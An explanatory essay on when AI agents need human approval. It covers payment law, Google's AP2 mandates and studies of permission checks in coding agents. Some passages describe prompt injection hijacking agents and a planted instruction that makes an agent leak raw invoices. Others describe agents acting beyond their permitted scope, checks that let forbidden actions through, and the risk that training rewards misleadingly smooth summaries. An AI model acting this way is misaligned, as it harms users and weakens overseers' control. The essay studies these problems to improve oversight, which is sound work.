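Regulation Z treats a credit card payment as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when the user's conduct leads others to believe it is authorized. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions too. Credit card customers can also dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. This helps if the agent ordered blue shoes and the shop sent red ones, but it is less likely to help if the agent ordered red ones by mistake.

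Regulation E also requires banks to fix "incorrect" transfers, and Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly take on the risk of agents' errors. But a bank that sent the right shop the exact amount the agent ordered has a strong argument that its transfer was correct. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, says the existing rules "have an uncertain application to agentic payments". Its members have an interest in the answer because they would have to make the refunds.

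In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive counts a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. Most online payments also need strong authentication, such as a fingerprint in a banking app, which the bank must link to a specific amount and payee. The user approves the payment at this step, but the app may show "€380 to the airline" without the travel date. If the user agreed to a card payment in advance without knowing the exact amount, the directive allows a refund within eight weeks when the charge was higher than the user could reasonably have expected. Charges within an agent's spending limit will rarely qualify.

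Both systems distinguish the customer's payments from a thief's. An agent that buys the wrong thing while acting within its permissions is not a thief, but the customer did not want the purchase.

### Google's protocol, step by step

Some technology companies are trying to make the user's permission easier to prove. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes digital *mandates*, which are records of what the user has permitted, signed so that tampering can be detected. A checkout mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the user's wallet or card network what payment the user has permitted.

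When the user is present, buying a flight could work like this:

1. The agent finds a flight and fills a cart. The airline signs the cart, including the price.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the purchase to the user. This is a screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model.
3. The user approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. Each contains a code computed from the cart, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different purchase.
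4. The wallet checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The airline checks the checkout mandate against the cart and takes the payment. The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

A user who will be away at the time of purchase gives approval in advance. The agent restates the request as it understands it, and the user signs "open" mandates that set conditions, such as a maximum price. These mandates work only with that agent's digital key, and the protocol recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. Later the agent fills a cart and itself signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. The airline and the wallet, again using ordinary code, check the closed mandates against the user's conditions and refuse the purchase if it breaks one. If they can't tell whether it meets a condition, they can ask the user to approve the purchase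 directly. A seller can also require this when the request is too vague.

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or elsewhere hijacks an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. Alice's class-booking assistant could ignore the limit in her prompt, but under AP2 the seller and the wallet enforce the limits she signed. A hijacked agent can still make a poor purchase within those limits.

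The standard conditions cover sellers, product identifiers, price, total budget, repeat purchases and the date of payment, but not the date of travel. Companies can define new conditions, and a seller that doesn't recognise one must treat it as unmet. A product identifier could also refer to one flight on one day, if the airline numbers its products that way.

The signed records would help in a dispute by showing what the user permitted and what the agent bought. But the AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, leaves dispute resolution outside its scope, so the records don't determine who pays.

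American contract law might settle the case where two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it. Section 10 lets the party that followed the procedure undo an error it would have caught. If an airline had agreed to check mandates and then sold a ticket that broke a signed condition, it might have to take the ticket back.

### A payroll agent with a ceiling

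IMDA's framework, which counts payments among the irreversible actions that should need approval, also describes an agent that works under advance authorisation. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses the agent to run the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the government contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at the base salary bill plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and records any that the credential does not allow. Salaries and bank account numbers stay inside that hardware, so the agent never receives them.

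Like an open mandate, the credential comes from a person and constrains the agent through something the agent doesn't control. The director has an advantage over most shoppers because payroll is predictable. If base salaries come to $200,000 and the margin is 5%, the ceiling is $210,000. Paying everyone twice would cost $400,000, so the hardware would block it. But a duplicate payment of a $3,000 expense claim could still fit under the ceiling and go through unless another check caught it.

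The credential also lasts for only one run. If ten people leave the company in June, the director has to set a lower figure in July and may notice then if the old one was wrong. A permanent limit of $210,000 would become looser as people left, without anyone deciding to loosen it.

### The wrong flight for $380

Suppose Ruth, who has moved from London to Boston, needs to be in Chicago on 4 May. In February she tells her agent to book a flight for "4/5" and authorises up to $400. The agent reads the date the American way and buys a non-refundable ticket for 5 April at $380.

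The contract probably binds her. Her own agent made the order, so the special right in section 10 doesn't apply. The payment was within her limit, and the airline is ready to fly her to Chicago on the date on the ticket. Unless the airline or the agent's provider chooses to help, she loses $380 and still needs a ticket for May.

With *per-purchase approval*, she would have seen the booking before paying. She might have caught the error, depending on how the screen showed the date. "Chicago, 4/5, $380" would look right to her, but "Monday 5 April" probably would not. If one booking in a hundred has the wrong date, the expected loss is $3.80 per booking. Thirty seconds of her time at $30 an hour costs 25 cents, so checking is worthwhile if she catches more than about 7% of the errors. For a $5 grocery item with the same error rate, the expected loss is 5 cents, so even a perfect check would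 cost more than it saved.

Approval also takes time. If the agent finds the fare at 2 a.m. and waits for Ruth to wake up, the price may have risen to $450.

*Advance authorisation* with only a price limit kept Ruth's loss below $400, as designed. A signed condition on the travel date would have prevented the error only if she had seen the date written out when she signed. If the agent had put its own misreading into the mandate and she had approved "4/5", the airline would have checked the ticket against the wrong date and found a match, and her signature would have been evidence against her. The step where the agent repeats back its task is therefore the most valuable part of the AP2 process for her, and it needs to include more than the price.

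A *refund right* would have let her fix the error afterwards. US rules have long required airlines to offer either free cancellation or a free hold for 24 hours on bookings made at least a week before departure. If her airline offered cancellation, she could have read the confirmation email that evening, cancelled, and got the $380 back, but the right would have expired if she first looked at the ticket in April.

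Agents could make refund rights much more expensive. People rarely book ten flights and cancel nine, but an agent can do this in seconds to hold seats while it compares prices. Airlines would lose sales on those seats and would probably raise fares or restrict agents' bookings. A refund right for agents' errors might therefore need a cap on cancellations, or the agent's provider might have to pay part of the cost, since it could most easily have had the agent ask Ruth which month she meant.

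### One careful decision or a blank cheque

The case for advance authorisation is strongest for people who use agents a lot. A household whose agent makes 60 purchases a month would spend 20 minutes a month on approvals at 20 seconds each, and its attention would probably fade, as the testers' did in Anthropic's study. It could instead spend ten minutes once setting limits on which shops the agent may use, what it may buy and how much it may spend, and those limits would apply equally strictly to every purchase. People can set them when they aren't in a hurry, before they see a website's warning that only two seats are left.

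The objection to advance authorisation is that people may give it as carelessly as they accept terms and conditions. A setup screen could ask, "Allow your assistant to make purchases up to $1,000 a month?" Someone who taps "yes" has authorised up to $12,000 a year without deciding what the agent should buy. This is riskier than carelessly approving a single purchase, because the authorisation covers everything the agent buys until it ends. If the law presumes that every resulting payment was authorised, the screen mostly protects the companies.

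This objection is right about broad permissions but weaker against narrow ones. "Economy flights to Chicago on Tuesday 4 May, up to $400, expiring on Friday" is a considered decision about a particular purchase, even though the agent chooses the flight. Yao's conditions for a waiver, that it be informed, specific and proportionate to the risk, would also work well here. A court could give a specific permission full effect and read a vague one narrowly against the company that wrote the screen. Providers would then have a reason to ask users for details, just as section 10 gives sellers a reason to show a confirmation page.

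### New rules in 2026

Card networks and lawmakers have started to write rules for agents. According to Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute services to merchants, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 added duties for agent platforms but no separate procedure for disputes over agents' purchases.

On 11 November the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation. Chargeflow reports that Article 26 covers consumer contracts made by AI agents. It would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers control the agent, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A conflict could arise if, for example, an airline paid Ruth's provider a commission. Ruth could not discover the commission by reviewing each ticket before approving it.

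The European Parliament and the member states had not yet taken positions on the proposed Digital Fairness Act when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog described it in *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that whether the act would protect consumers well from problems with AI agents still needs study. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes parts of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much responsibility with users.

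Settings that limit an agent's purchases help people who open the settings page and know what limits they want, but many people will keep whatever the provider chose. If the default is $1,000 a month at any shop, the agent can spend that much without the user having approved a purpose or an amount, unless the user changes the setting. A default of zero until the user names a purpose and an amount would protect more people, though they would have to answer a few questions before the agent bought anything.

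## Permission requests from a coding agent

Ruth has one flight to approve, but a developer working with a coding agent may get a hundred requests in an afternoon. Nearly all of them are for harmless commands, and perhaps one is for a command that deletes a database. Claude Code used to ask by default before every command or file change. In August 2026, Anthropic began handing most of these decisions to a second AI model, after an experiment in which people stopped only about one dangerous command in seven.

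### From prompts to an automated check

Many developers had already bypassed the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Without an automated check, these users' commands would often have run with no review.

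Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the check in March 2026 as an option. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent may read files and edit those in the project folder without approval, since the developer can review the edits later.
2. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go to the check. A fast first pass answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags a command, the model takes a slower second look and reasons before it decides.
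3. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.
4. If the check blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets prompts again.

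Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, lists `terraform destroy` among the commands that the check blocks by default. A user can lift the block only by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. Grigorev would therefore have had to state what he wanted destroyed, which takes more thought than agreeing that a command "looked logical". But he would probably have named the duplicate servers, and a check that can't read Terraform's output might not have detected that the command covered the whole course platform.

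By November the check was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. OpenAI had made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and a separate agent reviews any step that would reach outside it. According to OpenAI, Codex now stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the steps it reviews. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the check in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews.

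OpenAI's reviewer approves a slightly larger share of permission requests than Claude Code's users, who approve 97%. Approval rates can't show who is paying attention, so someone has to test reviewers with a command that a careful one would refuse.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded the answers, and Anthropic compared them with the check's decisions on the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

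| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check stopped 89%.

The right-hand column suggests that a person would not be a useful second line of defence either. The testers stopped six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The commands that the check missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

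The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking for approval less often might only keep a user's catch rate near 17%, which is still poor.

Anthropic also reported that, in real use, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code sometimes presents before it starts editing, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic then examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful each session was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A grade of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Of the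 manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the check.

### Reasons for caution

Anthropic sells the product it tested and gains if customers let agents work longer without stopping, which is a reason to replicate the study. But a modest bias could hardly produce the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

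The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A developer who has spent two years building a database may read a command that mentions it more carefully than a tester would. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which gave them a reason to concentrate that most developers don't have at the end of a workday.

The figures from flagged sessions are weaker evidence. Anthropic's article does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of sessions with the check, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all sessions with the check, and manual approval would look slightly better. Users also chose their own mode, and those who worked on live systems may have kept the prompts because their work was risky.

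Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers are using, and warns in its documentation that the check "does not guarantee safety". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that constant approval requests don't make people safe. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, particularly about attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads.

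Two independent tests have used a harder kind of request, in which the user's goal is clear but the limits on what the agent may do are not. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, from April 2026, gave Claude Code 128 such tasks, and 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission went ahead. One reason was that edits to project files skip the check, and these made up more than a third of all actions that changed something. The check also let through 70% of the forbidden actions it examined and blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

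*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a later version did better on the same tasks but still missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions. The check in Codex missed 78 of 84, and the one in Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, missed 28 of 35. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old test files for a range of tickets and means only their own files. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files too, and the check approves. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

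When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope to each request, Claude Code's check missed only 8% of the same forbidden actions. It blocked 2% of the permitted ones, down from 42%.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because its testers saw commands that anyone would recognize as dangerous. But they do show that a user could contribute information the check lacks, namely whose files they meant. Human approval should do better on these tasks than in Anthropic's experiment, provided the prompt shows whose files the command will delete. Neither test included human reviewers, so this is a guess.

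### When a review is worth 50 cents

A review prevents only the share of harmful commands that the reviewer catches, *c*. Under Hand's formula, it is therefore worth its cost *B* when the loss *L* from a dangerous command is greater than

*B* / (*P* × *c*),

where *P* is the probability that a command is dangerous.

As before, we assume that a review costs 50 cents of a developer's time and that one command in 10,000 is dangerous. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for riskier commands, of which one in 100 is dangerous.

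| Reviewer | Share of dangerous commands the person stops | Review pays if the loss exceeds (1 in 10,000) | Review pays if the loss exceeds (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, no automated check | 13.6% | $37,000 | $370 |
| A person after 50 prompts, no automated check | 5% | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| A person, after the check has run | 0.57% (6 of 1,053) | $880,000 | $8,800 |

The catch rates were measured on Anthropic's testers, but the price of a review and both probabilities are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that every missed command causes the full loss, that stopping one prevents all of it, and that reviewers never waste time by refusing a harmless command. If a developer who knows the system catches twice as many dangerous commands as a tester did, each threshold falls by half.

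If the database is again worth $100,000, the expected loss is $10 per command, and the check prevents $8.90 of it. A person alone prevents $1.36, which justifies the 50 cents the review costs. A person who reviews everything the check has allowed also costs 50 cents, but prevents only about six cents more than the check alone. A law that required a human to approve every command would therefore waste a good deal of money if the check ran too. If developers treated human approval as a reason to leave out the check, the law would make the database much less safe.

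The right-hand column helps explain why Anthropic can publish these results and still advise customers to review production changes. Commands that change production are more likely to be dangerous, and the losses are larger. If one command in 100 could destroy something that costs more than $8,800 to replace, a human review is worth 50 cents even after the check has run, and even if the reviewer's catch rate is as low as the testers'.

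Hand's formula also counts losses to other people, whereas a developer deciding whether to read a prompt may think mainly about their own time. If the database holds customers' records, the developer pays the 50 cents and the customers bear much of the loss, which is a reason for the law to set the standard of care instead of leaving it to the developer. A court applying the formula should also consider the check. Anthropic no longer charges most of its subscribers to run it, so a company that switched it off and relied on prompts would have trouble showing that the check was too great a burden.

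### Agents that wear down their overseers

The catch rates in the table might also fall over time. Mitchell and colleagues, who extend Bainbridge's "irony of automation" to AI agents, argue that supervising agents wears down a person's attention and skill. A supervisor has to do their own work, follow a long and fast stream of the agent's actions, and judge each request as an expert would. Few people can keep that up, so supervisors start to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan as an account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

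Mitchell and colleagues add that this could make the agents worse. Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training may reward agents for confident, simplified summaries, which make problems even harder to notice. They present this loop as a risk and do not claim to have observed it.

Some of the remedies it proposes concern the product. A developer could write down what they expect a command to do before seeing the agent's explanation. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes at once, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. A company could measure its reviewers, for example by tracking whether they spend less and less time on each request, or by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

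Other remedies concern the workplace. Employees would regularly do their tasks without AI and learn to recognise their own fatigue. They would take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts. Employers would choose reviewers who understand the work, would not let people review output they stand to benefit from, and would drop productivity targets that reward quick approval.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer some objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep in mind. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They concede that explanations help, but reply that reading one takes the same attention that long sessions use up. A third is that well-aligned agents will make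 oversight unnecessary. They reply that developers often train such agents on the approval of the same tired people.

Anthropic's experiment supports the part of this argument about fatigue but provides little evidence about lasting loss of skill. The testers' catch rate fell within a single session, and they may have been fresh again the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for the slower decline mostly on developers' own accounts and on studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The difference matters because a break restores attention but not a skill that somebody has lost or never learned.

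Their remedies also cost money. If a developer who answers 2,000 requests a month spends one working day a month coding without AI, that day costs $720 at $90 an hour. This adds 36 cents per request, which raises the price of a review from 50 to 86 cents. If better approvals were the only benefit, the day would have to raise the catch rate from 13.6% to about 23% to keep the threshold in Hand's formula the same. An increase that large seems possible, but nobody knows whether one day a month would produce it.

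Planted errors seem to offer the most benefit for the effort. Anthropic's dangerous command was a planted error, and a company could run the same test on its own staff. It could then show a court what share of planted errors its staff caught, a figure Uber did not have for its reviewers in Kraków. The test is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager could use the results to punish people who are simply tired.

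The irony of automation also applies to an automated check. The check spares the developer most permission prompts, so the developer loses most of the practice in judging them. After three blocks in a row, the prompts return, and the developer has to judge an unusual command in the middle of work they have not been following.

### Too many requests, or too little information?

These data may show a problem with human approval itself, or only with frequent requests that tell people very little. The typical prompt shows one line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed how agents ask for approval and found that these per-command prompts are the most common kind in real products and carry the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it permits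 whatever the script contains. The paper also examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched approval off, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better screen helps. In their main example, a user wants an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

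The study divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens, and each volunteer made 12 decisions. Those who saw a bare prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43% for those who saw the exact details of the action, and 32.5% for those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth screen organised the same facts around the consequence, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoices, and its users approved 24%. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the further drop from reorganising them might be due to chance.

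Better screens took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the bare prompt and 33 seconds with the consequence screen, which cost about 41 and 83 cents at $90 an hour. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, the extra 42 cents per decision is worthwhile when the loss from a dangerous command exceeds about $14,000.

That figure is surely too optimistic, because half the requests in the study were unsafe and the participants must soon have noticed this. With the bare prompt they stopped 45% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command in a whole session, stopped 13.6%. The tasks and the people were different, but the rarity of dangerous commands probably explains part of the gap. If the better screen helped only a tenth as much in real work, the loss would have to exceed about $140,000. Planted errors might help here too, by giving reviewers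 something to find.

Users reject 39% of plans, a figure often cited in favour of approving plans instead of commands. Anthropic takes it as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, and they probably do, since a plan is in plain language and arrives before the work has begun. But the figure does not measure how often people catch dangerous steps. People also reject plans because they prefer a different design, which prevents no harm, and Anthropic did not test how many people would find a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

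Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't seem to take more care when approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, which was not significantly different from the other developers. Those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. These findings are self-reported, and heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Still, they offer little support for a law that tries to solve the problem with a warning about automation bias.

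Developers also approve requests quickly for reasons other than fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit or pressure to deliver. An employer who sets a deadline that leaves no time to read the prompts has more influence over the catch rate than the developer who approves them. Htin's argument about drivers, that a rule shouldn't demand attention they can't sustain, applies to these developers too.

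When Wu and colleagues asked where agents should stop, 65% of the developers chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Both are sensible places to stop. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found in a simulation that asking less often helps only if the remaining requests are the important ones. One policy required approval only for payment amounts and new payees, and most of the successful attacks were ones it allowed without approval.

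Asking for approval only at the end can waste time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes in multi-step tasks. A few confirmations along the way reduced completion time by about 14% compared with a single one at the end, because people caught errors before the agent built more work on them. Four in five participants preferred the intermediate confirmations. The study measured wasted time, not serious harm, but it suggests that approval at well-chosen moments can save more time than it takes, even when nothing dangerous happens.

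The evidence so far is strong against showing a one-line prompt before every command. The evidence on rare, well-explained requests is much thinner, since no study has measured how many dangerous commands people catch when they see only one such request a week.

The evidence is better for having people state limits before the agent starts. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 ambiguous tasks with the permitted scope written into the request, and none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. However, the researchers took their limits from the answer key, while a real user has to think of them. Grigorev would never have thought to write "don't delete the course database", because he had no idea that it was in danger. But he could have written "delete only the servers you created tonight", which would have protected the database too.

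## Three ways to decide when an agent must ask

Most developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to stop before touching production code or when instructions were ambiguous. A rule based on such a preference has to specify in advance which actions need approval. Singapore's regulator starts from the type of action, while a Californian bill started from the sector. Utah is testing an AI system that would need less approval as its record grows.

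### Singapore's triggers

IMDA's framework for AI agents is voluntary. The current version, 1.5, dates from May 2026 and recommends human approval in four situations:

- *high-stakes actions*, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create liability;
- *irreversible actions*, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
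- *atypical behaviour*, such as opening a database outside the agent's job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- *user-defined limits*, such as any purchase above an amount the user has set.

Only the trigger for atypical behaviour works without a list of actions, but it needs a record of what is normal. It might have stopped Ilse's recruitment agent when the website began losing certificates, but only if the software compared that day's 90 rejections with the totals for earlier days, because no single rejection looked unusual.

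IMDA also describes four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. Under "agent and human collaborate", the agent asks at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can take over at any time. Under "agent operates, human approves", it asks only after a failure or at a critical step, such as a payment above a set amount. At the loosest level, the agent never asks, though someone may audit its work later. The framework leaves the choice to each company, so a $300 payment could need approval at one company and not at another, even though IMDA lists payments as irreversible.

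The request should be short and clear about the risk, and IMDA advises against long logs. However, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when their screen included the user's instructions and a full log. For simple actions, IMDA suggests a choice between approving and refusing. A person reviewing a plan should be able to edit it. For high-risk actions, a company can require a written reason before anyone approves or refuses. Grigorev would probably have written that he was deleting duplicate servers. He would have been wrong, but a court looking for knowledge or carelessness would find that record of his belief more useful than a click.

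IMDA suggests checking on reviewers by tracking how often they override the agent, how long they take, and whether anyone's decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who sees 500 requests has about a 61% chance of refusing none of them. That reviewer would have the same override rate as one who approves everything unread. Response times can expose some unread approvals, since nobody reads an 1,100-word post in two seconds, but a reviewer who takes five minutes may have spent them on something else.

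IMDA recommends that the system deny an action by default if no approver is reachable or if the company has no approval policy for a new kind of action. Under this rule, Alice's assistant would have left her class unbooked while she slept. Denying new kinds of action by default also means the company has to foresee fewer of them, but only if the software recognises them as new. It might not recognise unpacking an archive, the step that led to the loss of Grigorev's database, because that looks like any other work with files.

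### Tencent's coding agent

IMDA's framework includes a case study of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from Tencent. CodeBuddy can read a project's files without asking the developer. It needs approval to edit a file, and that approval expires when the session ends. It also needs approval to run a shell command or fetch a web page. For outside tools, it follows rules that allow an action, block it or require CodeBuddy to ask first. The developer must also confirm that any newly connected tool server is trustworthy.

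Before changing anything, the agent proposes to back up the database. The command is long and cryptic, so CodeBuddy adds an explanation in plain language, saying that it will create a compressed copy, save it in a backup folder and leave the original unchanged. This is much better than showing the command alone, but if the agent has misunderstood the command, its explanation may repeat the mistake. Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations away from its automated check for a related reason.

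CodeBuddy covers three of IMDA's triggers fairly well. Tencent sets stricter defaults for riskier tools, and developers can adjust them for each project. A monitor checks for atypical commands, including ones the developer has already allowed. In IMDA's example, a developer has allowed a command that downloads documentation, and CodeBuddy can ask for approval again when a later version also writes an unexpected file.

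The defaults handle irreversible actions less well because they depend on the tool, and one shell command may list files while another deletes a database. Oddly, permission to edit files ends with the session, even though a developer can usually undo an edit, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or a command. A developer who permanently allows `python3 migrate.py` also allows whatever someone later adds to that script. The monitor would have to detect the change in the script itself, because the command would look the same.

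### Forty requests a day

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the best available estimate of how often an agent would have to ask if only irreversible actions needed approval. It studied 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by customers' agents. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some of the calls only read data, so they are not actions in the sense used here.

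At that rate, an agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would make 40 requests. Answering them would take a person about 13 minutes, at 20 seconds each. Approving all 5,000 actions would take almost 28 hours.

The figure of 40 holds only if software can identify every irreversible action before it happens. Suppose it recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of other actions. The person would then get 36 justified requests and 99 unnecessary ones, while four irreversible actions would happen without approval. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more prompts in a session, and the combined 135 requests would exceed that number unless the person spread them over the day.

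Agents also vary widely around this average. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and the sample overrepresents agents that take many small steps. An agent that answers customers' emails might do something irreversible in one action out of five, which would mean 1,000 requests a day. Some of the calls may have come from simulations, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data because of privacy limits.

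Claude also judged that 73% of the calls had a human in the loop "in some way", which is broader than approval. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. So at least 27% of the calls showed no sign of a person, although some customers may review the results in systems that Anthropic can't see. If the same is true of irreversible actions, at least 11 of the 40 would currently happen with nobody visibly involved.

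An irreversibility trigger would still let many harmful actions through without approval. If an agent changes the dose in a patient's record, a nurse can correct it in seconds, but only if someone notices before the patient takes the pills. IMDA's high-stakes trigger would cover that change, but a company has to decide which records are sensitive. The 0.8% also doesn't include the extra approval requests this trigger would add.

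### A Californian bill for critical infrastructure

California's SB 833, introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in February 2025, would have based the requirement for human approval on the sector where AI is used. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025) describes oversight requirements for state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their failure or misuse would do grave damage. According to a summary by LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, the required oversight includes real-time monitoring and human approval of the plans or actions that the AI proposes.

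The words "plans or actions" matter because approving a plan can take much less time than approving each action. Suppose a state water agency has an agent that adjusts the pumps on a canal once a minute. If a person must approve each adjustment, that is 1,440 approvals a day, or eight hours of work at 20 seconds each, and nearly all would be for trivial changes. If approving a plan is enough, an engineer could authorise the agent each morning to keep the water level within a certain range. This advance authorisation would take a few minutes and probably get more of the engineer's attention.

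Lawmakers changed the bill several times. One version, as BillTrack50 summarises it, also required reports of "AI adverse events", such as deaths, serious injuries and major disruptions, with penalties of up to $500 for each week of failure to report. Amendments in July 2025 removed adverse event reporting from the title, as the heading in GovBuddy's *SB 833* shows, and apparently from the bill. Its removal was a loss even for supporters of human approval, since the reports could have shown whether approval was working. The bill would also have had the state's technology department provide safety training, according to AGORA's *California SB 833*.

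Senator Jerry McNerney argued that California had no consistent approach to overseeing AI in its most vital sectors. He described his bill as "commonsense safeguards" in his office's *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in June 2025, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 15 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833*. Outside the legislature, Htin objected that the bill demanded a vigilance that people cannot sustain. The bill then stalled in the Appropriations Committee, which reviews what legislation will cost the state. The committee held it "under submission" on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833*.

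In February 2026 McNerney tried again with a narrower bill, SB 1011. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that it covers AI in utilities' electricity and gas systems and would require a human in the loop for high-risk decisions. The amended SB 833 applied to state agencies, so a private power company could have run its part of the grid without the required approvals. Under the new bill, too, the need for approval depends on both the sector and the kind of action, so an agent would presumably need approval to cut off a district's power but not to schedule meter readings.

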